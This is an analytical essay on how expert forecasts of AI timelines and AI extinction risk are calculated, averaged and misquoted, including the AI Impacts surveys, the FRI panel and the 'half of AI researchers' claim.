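The researchers found limited evidence that people give new results more weight when intervals are wide. Among participants whose k fell between 0 and 1, that weight was about 0.12 higher, relative to the Bayesian benchmark, with wide intervals than with narrow ones, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers allowed k to range from −0.5 to 1.5, the difference shrank to 0.07 and was no longer significant. A third test, on a wider sample, gave an estimate in the opposite direction that was also not significant. The answers were noisy, with only 55 percent of the k values falling between 0 and 1.

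A follow-up asked online workers how much they would pay for studies of different precision. Bayesians with the participants' starting beliefs would have paid about 40 tokens for a study with a confidence interval 5.3 points wide and about 5 tokens for one with an interval 14.3 points wide. Participants offered about 22 and 17, so they greatly undervalued the extra precision. They would also pay more for a 99 percent interval than for a 95 percent interval that expressed the same precision, which suggests that many didn't understand what the intervals meant.

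In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found that people revise their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence. They found this in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, betting markets and financial markets. If officials treat AI forecasts the same way, they give too much weight to a percentage someone made up on a podcast and too little to one backed by years of careful work.

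So a missing range may do less damage to officials' estimates than critics suppose, since officials might have made little use of it anyway. But a range can still affect decisions. Vivalt and Coville also asked 308 participants to divide a small amount of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one randomly chosen person's allocation. They first showed participants real study results, randomly varying which cash transfer results they saw. Results that were 1 percentage point better raised the share for cash transfers by 7.1 percentage points. Wide confidence intervals cut it by 8.4 points, from an average share of about 36 percent. People who gave the width too little weight when updating their beliefs could still dislike paying for something uncertain.

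This experiment comes closest of any here to showing a policy effect, because a randomly assigned number changed how officials, aid staff and researchers chose to spend money. But it was a workshop exercise with a small budget, and most of the participants weren't policymakers. It is also sensible to give more money to a programme with better results.

Policymakers in the study began with higher and more confident expectations than researchers, even though they knew less about the programmes. Yet Vivalt and Coville found no significant differences in bias between policymakers, practitioners and researchers, or between these groups and online workers. In most of the tests, participants gave more weight to results that were better than they expected. Whether this applies to AI risk is unknown, but if it does, people would give more weight to a reassuring figure than to an alarming one.

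### Passing a warning from person to person

All of these participants got their numbers directly from the experimenter, but most officials hear about an AI forecast after several other people have repeated it. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, studied such retelling by having people pass messages about a risk along a chain.

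The message gradually lost content as people retold it, but their sense of the risk passed down the chain and grew stronger through social influence. Someone near the end could therefore hold a firmer view than someone near the start while knowing less about the reasons for it. In computer simulations of the process, small initial biases tended to become more extreme, even when the original message contradicted them.

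Retelling can amplify doubt about a risk as well as alarm. According to the summary of earlier work in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*, people tend to pass on whatever fits their initial view of a risk and leave out what goes against it, which can drive groups with different starting views further apart. Suppose a worried group and a sceptical group both hear that "AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this century if governments do nothing". The worried group might repeat "10 percent chance of catastrophe", and the sceptical group might repeat "experts think catastrophe is unlikely". Both versions leave out the time limit and the condition about governments.

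This experimentally supports the idea that detachment happens in ordinary conversation. But an overall loss of content doesn't show whether people keep repeating the number after they drop its caveats. To test that, researchers could start many chains with a complete AI forecast and record which parts remain after each retelling. They should also ask each person for a probability, because a growing sense of danger might come from the message's tone rather than the number.

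### The missing test of AI figures

In the health-consultation experiment reported in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, coverage that played up the risks of generative AI raised perceived risk under every combination of the other conditions. The partial eta squared was 0.195, so the coverage accounted for about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk that the other factors left unexplained. Describing the system as a professional model lowered perceived risk.

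But the researchers varied the slant of the coverage, the description of the model and how the model compared with people's expectations. They did not vary an expert's probability of catastrophe or a date for AGI, and perceived risk in a health consultation is very different from both. The experiments on judges, aid officials and chains of retelling don't isolate the effect of such a number either. The lack of such a test is the main gap in the causal case against headline figures.

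A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to read versions of the same article about AI risk that differ only in the probability an expert gives. The figure would be 1 percent for one group, 10 percent for a second and 50 percent for a third, while a fourth group would read the article without a figure. A fifth group would read nothing about AI. Everyone would then give their own probability for the same event over the same period and say whether they support a specific measure, such as licensing for the largest AI models.

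The experiment needs a group that reads the article without a figure, to separate the figure's effect from that of the article's arguments. Suppose support for licensing is 50 percent among people who read nothing, 60 percent among those who read the article without a figure, and 61 percent among those who read it with "10 percent" included. An experimenter who compared only the first and last groups would attribute the whole 11-point rise to the figure, although the arguments account for 10 of those points. If support were instead 51 percent among those who read the article without the figure, the figure would account for 10 of the 11 points.

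Experiments could reasonably start with members of the public, since neither the legal studies nor Vivalt and Coville's found a clear difference in bias between professionals and other people. A second survey a few weeks later would show whether any shift lasts.

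## How survey wording and averaging determine the headline AI date

The experiments with judges, aid officials and chains of retelling all started from a number that somebody else had already produced. The best-known forecasts of human-level AI come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, carried out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisers' choice of questions and averaging method can move the forecast date by decades. The date people most often quote from the 2023 survey, 2047, was calculated from the answers, and AI Impacts never asked anyone about that year. Other ways of handling the same survey's answers give dates from 2040 to 2116.

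This history mostly concerns detachment, and it doesn't test anchoring or policy effect.

### From the questionnaire to 2047

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues in the previous year. They were about 15 percent of the people contacted. Each researcher asked about timing gave three pairs of a year and a probability.

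The organisers asked for these pairs in two ways. Half the researchers got "fixed-probabilities" questions, which asked in how many years the chance of HLMI would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half got "fixed-years" questions, which asked how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each person was randomly assigned one version and kept it throughout the survey.

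People with settled beliefs should describe the same beliefs either way. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers, and the medians are well apart:

| Fixed probability | Median answer | Fixed period | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

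The typical researcher in the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. The typical researcher in the fixed-years group gave it a 30 percent chance within 20 years and a 50 percent chance within 40. The fixed-years group also gave later dates for when machines could do a retail salesperson's job. Its median answer was a 50 percent chance by 2043, which was later than about 85 percent of the answers in the fixed-probabilities group.

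Grace and colleagues calculated an overall HLMI date of 2040 for the group given fixed probabilities and 2057 for the group given fixed years, which are 17 and 34 years after the survey. Sarma and colleagues at RAND put the effect of framing at ten to 15 years, a little less than the gap between these two dates. Earlier rounds also produced later dates with fixed years. The years listed in the question may act as anchors, but the survey had no group that could test this. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

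To combine the two kinds of answer, they first turn each researcher's three points into a curve that gives a probability for every year. They use a gamma distribution, in which the probability of HLMI arriving t years from now is proportional to

t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ)

The number k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. For a researcher who gave the median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, k = 1.5 and θ of about 17 fit well, putting the 10, 50 and 90 percent points at about 5, 20 and 53 years.

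Other answers fit worse, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave an event a 90 percent chance of happening within 150 years, but Adamczewski found that the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent. When he tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the overall result barely changed, so curve fitting matters much less than the wording.

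The next step is to average the curves. For each year, Grace and colleagues take the mean of all the researchers' probabilities. An invented survey with three respondents shows what this does, and what would happen if they used the median instead:

| HLMI by | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 60% | 5% | 1% | 22% | 5% |
| 2045 | 90% | 15% | 2% | 36% | 15% |
| 2055 | 98% | 40% | 12% | 50% | 40% |
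| 2060 | 99% | 50% | 13% | 54% | 50% |
| 2075 | 100% | 90% | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| 2100 | 100% | 99% | 35% | 78% | 99% |

The headline date would be 2055 with the mean and 2060 with the median. The two methods differ more at the ends. By 2035 the mean is already 22 percent because Ana is so confident, and in 2100 it is still below 80 percent because Chloe is so doubtful. Adamczewski found that in the real answers, too, the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so using the median makes the group look more certain about when HLMI will arrive.

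Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would give a useless figure, because a few extreme answers would dominate it. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median answer for when the chance of HLMI would reach 90 percent was 50 years, but the mean was about 457,000 years. Some of the people who gave enormous numbers may have meant "never", which a gamma curve can't represent because it always approaches 100 percent eventually.

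Averaging log-odds, as in the earlier example of an official combining her estimate with an expert's, would not work either. Many of the fitted curves are so close to 0 or 100 percent in a given year that a computer treats them as certain, and a single certain answer would determine the average regardless of the others.

Finally, the headline date depends on which point on the average curve someone chooses to report. The 2023 curve for HLMI reaches 10 percent in 2027, 20 percent in 2031, 50 percent in 2047 and 80 percent in 2110. By convention, the 50 percent year becomes the headline, so a reader who sees only "2047" can't tell that 79 years separate the 20 and 80 percent points.

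The published graph can also give a false impression of agreement. Grace and colleagues drew a 95 percent confidence band around the average curve. This band shows how precisely they measured the average. They point out that it is narrower than in 2022 because more people took part, and that the respondents' predictions had not converged. According to Adamczewski, a band containing 95 percent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

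### Why full automation of labour came out 69 years later

AI Impacts asked a separate group about full automation of labour, and the 774 answers produced a 50 percent date of 2116. Grace and colleagues call the gap between this date and the HLMI date surprising. They reason that an occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so HLMI should bring full automation or come close to it. They don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities.

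One difference between the questions is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Respondents who feared a war or another disaster could account for it in their answer about full automation but had to ignore it for HLMI.

A rough calculation suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. In the fixed-years groups, the median answer was a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 40 years, assuming no disruption, and a 10 percent chance of full automation within 50 years. If HLMI makes full automation feasible, then

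chance of full automation within 50 years ≥ chance of no disruption × 50%

For the left side to be only 10 percent, the chance of no disruption could be at most 20 percent, so typical AI researchers would have to think a major disruption to science within 40 years was at least 80 percent likely. The calculation isn't exact because the medians come from different people, but only a very pessimistic group would produce the gap this way.

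Question order is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, most often one in computing, mathematics or the sciences. Full automation can't happen until the slowest occupation is automated, so having just thought of a slow one may have led respondents to give later dates. HLMI similarly depends on the hardest task, but nothing in that question prompted people to think of one. AI Impacts could test this explanation by omitting the preliminary questions for a random half of respondents.

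Respondents may also have misread the question. Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", yet Sarma and colleagues describe the full automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If policy researchers can read the question that way, some respondents may have too. Other respondents may have thought of occupations as including physical work and tasks as mostly mental.

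Whatever the cause, the HLMI date became the headline. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small and mostly academic, but he didn't pick the works for being careless, so it is better evidence of detachment than a collection of bad headlines. VentureBeat also put the HLMI result in its headline and left full automation for further down the article.

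The organisers disclosed the later date in the paper's abstract, immediately after the HLMI figures, and AI Impacts wrote in its launch post that the two questions "got very different answers". Writers may have preferred HLMI because it came first, because its date was sooner, or because "every task" sounds closer to what people mean by AGI.

Leaving out 2116 also removes the best available warning about how far readers can rely on 2047. Grace and colleagues say that if small changes in a question produce large changes in the answers, the average answer to any one version is not an accurate guide. They add that averages of many noisy guesses have sometimes been fairly accurate in other fields. That is a reason to keep running surveys, but it doesn't show which of two averages 69 years apart is more accurate.

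### A re-analysis that gives 2073

Adamczewski thinks publishing two dates and hoping for careful readers is largely futile, because one result will spread and people can more easily choose the one they already believe. He therefore pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, weighting each question equally, and used the median of the curves instead of the mean. His combined forecast reaches a probability of 20 percent in 2048, 50 percent in 2073 and 80 percent in 2103.

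The 2023 survey has therefore produced all of these dates:

| Answers used | How the curves were combined | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed probabilities only | Mean | 2040 |
| HLMI, fixed years only | Mean | 2057 |
| HLMI, both versions | Mean | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, both versions | Mean | 2116 |
| HLMI and full automation together | Median | 2073 |

Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 must come from including the occupation answers. Adamczewski notes that when he keeps the two questions separate, his method and the original give very similar 50 percent dates. The switch to the median mainly narrows the forecast's range. For full automation alone, the original method doesn't reach 80 percent until 2843, because a large group of researchers thinks it very unlikely even centuries from now.

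When researchers estimate the probability of full automation by 2080 and 2100, their answers cluster near zero and near 100 percent. A mean of around 50 percent therefore describes a view that few of them hold.

The 2073 date isn't the survey's true answer either. Adamczewski rates his confidence that pooling the questions is an improvement as "moderate", and in using the median as "very low". A critic could also object that the pooled date answers a question no respondent was asked, and that people whose answers depend this much on wording may have no stable opinion to average. Adamczewski replies that the original analysis already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which have the same problem, and that a usable result requires some pooling.

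He is firmer that, if at all possible, nobody should reduce the forecast to the year with a 50 percent chance. His short version is that the surveyed experts think full automation of tasks or occupations is unlikely (20 percent) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80 percent) will be by 2103. A longer version adds how much the researchers disagreed, with the middle half giving probabilities from 1 to 60 percent for 2048.

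AI Impacts recommended *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* to its readers. Press coverage of the next survey round still gave separate dates for HLMI and for all occupations, with HLMI first.

### The series since 2016, and how late it arrives

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of the fourth round. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, it moved the HLMI date to 2042 and the date for all occupations to 2098. AI Impacts ran no rounds between 2016 and 2022, so the full series has four entries:

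| Answers collected | Respondents | HLMI, 50% date | Full automation of labour, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | more than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts originally published the 2022 survey's date as 2059, and Portfolio still uses that figure. Grace and colleagues later corrected the date to 2060 after small changes to their code and data cleaning.

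Changes between rounds are easier to trust than any single date, because the organisers keep the questions almost identical. The move from 2060 to 2047 is smaller than the gap between the two framings in 2023, but it doesn't depend on which framing people prefer. Even the fixed-years group, which gave the later dates in 2023, put HLMI earlier than the combined 2022 forecast. The organisers also invited authors from six venues in 2023 instead of two, and found that this had no notable effect on opinions.

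It is less clear that researchers learned enough in the 14 months between those rounds to justify a 13-year shift. Both surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones, whose expected dates moved only one year earlier on average. Eleven of the 32 moved later. Researchers may have changed their minds more about the distant future than about the next decade, or their answers to very broad questions may shift easily.

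The results also take a long time to appear. AI Impacts collected the fourth round's answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, about 21 months later. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech site SMARTmania, gives the same dates. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked for recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. Three months later, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed them as "coming soon".

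In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues called the 2023 survey the most recent large-scale expert survey and gave its HLMI date of 2047. This was correct based on public information. AI Impacts had not yet published a revision, so this isn't a case of an old date persisting after a newer one came out. But a policymaker who read that passage would have got an opinion more than two years old, when the same survey's date had recently moved by 13 years in 14 months.

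The citation made the figure look newer than it was. Researchers gave their answers in October 2023, the preprint appeared in January 2024, and the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), came out in October 2025. Sarma and colleagues cite the journal version, so anyone who copies "2047 (Grace et al., 2025)" into a briefing gives the year of publication and omits the date of the forecast.

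Even the fourth round was out of date when it appeared, because its respondents had answered before the events of 2025 and 2026. Portfolio also reports that the organisers think researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues where AI Impacts found people to invite.

### A median of 2050 that means about 40 percent

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, so its answers are far more recent than those of AI Impacts. Its expert median for AGI is 2050, which is close to 2047 but doesn't mean the same thing.

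The institute first asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80 percent. The institute then asked what year they expected this to happen, assuming it happened before 2100. The median answer was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

To get the plain probability for 2050, you have to multiply the chance that the condition holds by the chance of an early enough date if it does:

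P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same multiplication works for the other years:

| Majority of the panel agrees AGI exists by | If it happens before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Without the assumption, the forecast reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability is 62.5 percent (0.50/0.80). That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. The superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80 percent, and their conditional median was 2047, which again implies about a 40 percent chance by the headline date.

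This condition is easy to miss because FRI explains it in the text, while the heading describes only "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A reporter who accurately quoted the date from the heading would still present a 40 percent chance as a 50 percent chance.

The 40 percent is only approximate, because the 80 percent and the 2050 are each summaries of many people's answers, and multiplying two medians doesn't generally give the median of the products. Take three invented panelists:

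| Panelist | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Eli | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Farah | 95% | 80% | 76% |

Multiplying the second column's median of 80 percent by the third column's median of 50 percent gives 40 percent. But the median of the panelists' own probabilities for 2050 is 30 percent, and the mean is about 43 percent. To get the exact figure, FRI would need to multiply each panelist's two answers before combining them.

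FRI's question is also about what panelists will say, and they could be slow to recognise AGI or disagree about it for years. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a problem with an earlier FRI question, which asked what percentage of panelists would later choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. FRI then reported the average answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who was sure that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid progress" would also be sure that most of the panel wouldn't. FRI has since corrected the wording. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

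Even after the correction for the condition, the FRI and AI Impacts dates describe different events. FRI's AGI must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beat a 90th percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. It can cost up to five times as much as human labour. HLMI includes physical tasks and has to cost less than human workers, so it is harder to achieve on both capability and cost. Yet AI Impacts' respondents in December 2024 gave HLMI an earlier date than FRI's experts gave AGI in 2026. The AI Impacts date has its own condition, that science continues without major disruption. Turning that date into a plain probability would require the respondents' estimate of how likely the condition is.

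## How one survey answer became "half of AI researchers say 10 percent"

The AI Impacts surveys ask about risk as well as dates. In 2023, a result from the 2022 round spread through talks, newspapers and television as the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction. The claim merges answers to three different questions. Some of its critics wrongly counted researchers who never saw a question as having declined to answer it.

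This history is mostly evidence about detachment, although an experiment on answer formats also bears on anchoring.

### Three questions about disaster

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 replies, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 percent.

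For the value question, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100 percent among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent. Forty-eight percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent, and a quarter gave it zero. Some of the zeros may not have been deliberate. The questionnaire from AI Impacts shows a zero already in each box, so anyone who left the last box untouched would have appeared to rule out an extremely bad outcome.

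"Extremely bad" could also cover disasters well short of extinction. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) writes that the wording seemed ambiguous in retrospect, so she added two more questions. One asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The other asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. Neither question set a time limit or told people to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist.

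| 2022 question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value: "extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming HLMI | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| Extinction: future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Control: human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |

The control question describes only one way for AI to cause extinction or disempowerment, so its probability can't logically be higher than the extinction question's. Yet its median was twice as high. AI Impacts suggests that this could be noise, because different people answered the two questions. It could also come from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. Noise could easily double the median here because people tend to answer in round numbers, and Grace notes that the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. A few different respondents could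 have moved it from one to the other.

### What Harris and Tegmark said

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, used the survey in their talk "The AI Dilemma". BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go* quotes Harris as saying that "50 percent of AI researchers" see at least a 10 percent chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". The Center's page for the podcast version, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), lists nearly the same sentence as its first takeaway.

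Harris's wording matches the control question, and his fraction is right for the people who answered it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell counted 81 people who gave 10 percent or more, half of 162. But Harris described respondents from two conferences as "AI researchers" in general, and he dropped the words about disempowerment. Someone who feared that humans would survive but permanently lose power to machines could have answered 10 percent without expecting extinction. The talk also attributed the result to "over 700 top academics and researchers", according to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. That figure counts everyone who took any part of the survey, more than four times the number who answered this question.

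The physicist Max Tegmark made a similar claim in Time magazine that April. His essay, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (Tegmark, 2023), compared AI to an approaching asteroid and cited a survey in which "half of AI researchers give AI at least 10% chance of causing human extinction". He didn't mention the inability to control AI, so the closest match is the extinction question. Its median was 5 percent, which means at least 75 of the 149 respondents said 5 percent or less, and fewer than half can have said 10 percent or more. Tegmark may have had the value question in mind, where 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, but that question asked about "extremely bad" outcomes and gave extinction only as an example.

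His numerical error is small, perhaps only a percentage point or two. Replacing "extremely bad" or "extinction or disempowerment" with plain extinction matters more, because it misreports what people were estimating.

Comparisons with planes took the claim further from the survey. Techdirt reports that Harris posted a picture of a crashed aircraft with the words "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES." The risk of a plane crash applies to a single flight, but the survey's respondents could have been thinking about any time in the future. The Manila Bulletin column *The dark side of AI* (2023) repeated the comparison and described the respondents as researchers that Harris and Raskin "spoke to", although they had answered an anonymous online survey.

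Some retellings are more careful. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the 48 percent figure with its year, its "at least" and the original words "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". It still describes the respondents as 738 conference "attendees", although AI Impacts contacted published authors and only 559 of them answered this question. The page calls Geoffrey Hinton a Nobel laureate, so it dates from October 2024 or later, and by then AI Impacts had already published a figure of 38 percent from the next round. Because the page gives the year, this isn't quite persistence, but readers wouldn't learn from it that the figure had fallen.

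### The "4 percent response rate"

In *Techdirt*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt called Harris's claim false and asked *The New York Times* and *Time* to correct the essays that had used it. She objected to the vague word "disempowerment" and the lack of a time limit. She also thought it was quite an exaggeration to describe Mitchell's 81 people as half of all AI researchers.

Her objections to the wording are fair, and so is her point that the respondents don't automatically speak for the whole field. The small number of answers, 162, is a weaker objection, because AI Impacts kept the survey short by showing each of the extra questions to a random part of the sample. This also weakens a related criticism, that only about 4 percent of the 4,271 researchers contacted answered the question. In the 2023 round, according to AI Impacts, an average of 96 percent of the people who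 saw an ordinary question answered it. If the same was true in 2022, about 169 people saw the control question and seven of them skipped it. That would mean the other 570 or so respondents never had the chance to answer, and the response rate for the question was close to 17 percent.

A survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts uses for comparison, had a 4 percent response rate.

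Asking a random subset makes the result less precise without biasing it. With 162 answers, a share of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points, so "half" means somewhere between 42 and 58 percent of people like those who replied. The value question provides further evidence beyond the 81 people behind that figure. Of the 559 people who answered it, about 268 (48 percent) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance.

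### Who didn't reply

Non-response to the whole survey is a more serious problem, because 83 percent of the people contacted didn't respond. Suppose half of the respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. The share among everyone contacted would be about 9 percent if all the non-respondents would have given a lower figure, and about 91 percent if they would all have given 10 percent or more. The survey answers alone can't narrow this range. Saying "half of AI researchers" assumes that non-respondents roughly resemble respondents.

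AI Impacts has some evidence for that assumption, mostly from 2023. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. The organisers offered $50 for taking part, which should attract people with no strong views. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. About 10 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as for the whole group.

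This last result is good evidence that the median isn't due to people who are deeply worried about AI. It is weaker evidence that the indifferent people who replied resemble those who didn't. It also doesn't rule out bias in the mean or in the share of answers at 10 percent or more, because Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher numbers.

Some researchers do refuse because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". From a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts inferred that such refusals might account for 10 percent of non-respondents, though it considers this unlikely. Even if a tenth of the 2022 non-respondents would all have given less than 10 percent,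 and the rest resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 10 percent would fall only from 50 to about 46 percent.

Other differences in who responded partly cancel out. In 2023, women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher risk estimates. So self-selection probably didn't create the result, but a 17 percent response rate is too low to support an exact "half".

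Weiss-Blatt also criticized the 2022 survey because no peer-reviewed journal had published it. That objection no longer applies, since Grace and colleagues published a journal article in October 2025 that covers both the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

### The 2023 answers and the "5 percent" headlines

In 2023, AI Impacts asked a much larger group the same questions and added a version of the extinction question limited to the next 100 years. Nearly every respondent got the value question and one of the other three, chosen at random.

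| 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value: "extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Extinction: future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control: human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The control question again got a higher median than the extinction question. The gap between their means is about 2.7 standard errors, so chance now looks like a poor explanation. Mentioning loss of control probably makes the danger easier to picture.

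Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent. The 51 percent must come from the control question, because the others have medians of 5 percent. People who repeat "half of AI researchers" are therefore, knowingly or not, citing the highest result from four wordings of the question. Grace and colleagues also mistakenly write "greater than 10%" when describing a chart that counts answers of "10% or higher". Because many respondents answered exactly 10 percent, the share above 10 percent could be much smaller.

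News reports of the 2023 survey mostly used the median instead. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens by citing a 5 percent chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". This combines the median from the extinction question with the wording of the control question, whose median was 10 percent. Felton (2024) wrote in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* that researchers overall put the odds at around five percent.

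Both reports make the median sound like a shared estimate. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) had already explained that the median is only the answer of the researcher in the middle of the range of opinion, and that a median of 5 percent doesn't mean 5 percent of researchers expect disaster.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected researchers' objections to the survey. Dietterich complained that some questions told people to assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher takes for granted. The value question was one of these. Someone who gives HLMI an 80 percent chance of ever existing, and an extremely bad outcome a 5 percent chance if it does, would put the overall risk of such an outcome from HLMI at 4 percent. But the extinction and control questions didn't include this assumption and got equal or higher medians,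 so the assumption can't explain the headline figure.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it because it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts hadn't invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders who have campaigned on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that it can easily find funding without pleasing anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias.

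Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts largely agrees on this point. It says people should treat the answers as rough estimates that call for more analysis, not as exact numbers to act on. It defends asking the question because many people had assumed that nobody working in AI was worried. The survey is strong evidence against that assumption whether the median is 5 percent or 10.

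### How the choice of statistic changes the risk

Suppose five researchers put the risk of extinction at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50 percent. Newspapers could report these same answers in three ways. One could use the median and say that researchers see a 5 percent risk. Another could use the mean, (1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 50)/5 = 13.6 percent, and say that they see a risk of nearly 14 percent. A third could count the two researchers who answered 10 percent or more and say that 40 percent of researchers see a risk of at least 10 percent.

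The statistics also respond differently when one person changes their mind:

| Answers (%) | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 10, 50 | 5% | 13.6% | 40% |
| 1, 2, 5, 10, 90 | 5% | 21.6% | 40% |
| 1, 2, 5, 9, 50 | 5% | 13.4% | 20% |
| 1, 2, 10, 10, 50 | 10% | 14.6% | 60% |

If the most worried person changes their answer from 50 to 90 percent, only the mean moves. If someone goes from 10 to 9 percent, the share of people answering 10 percent or more is cut in half, although opinion has barely changed. If the person in the middle goes from 5 to 10 percent, the median doubles.

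The same thing happened with real answers to the value question. The median was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so a headline based on it would have shown no change. But the mean rose from 9 percent to 14 and then fell back to 9, and the share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 50 percent chance rose from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022.

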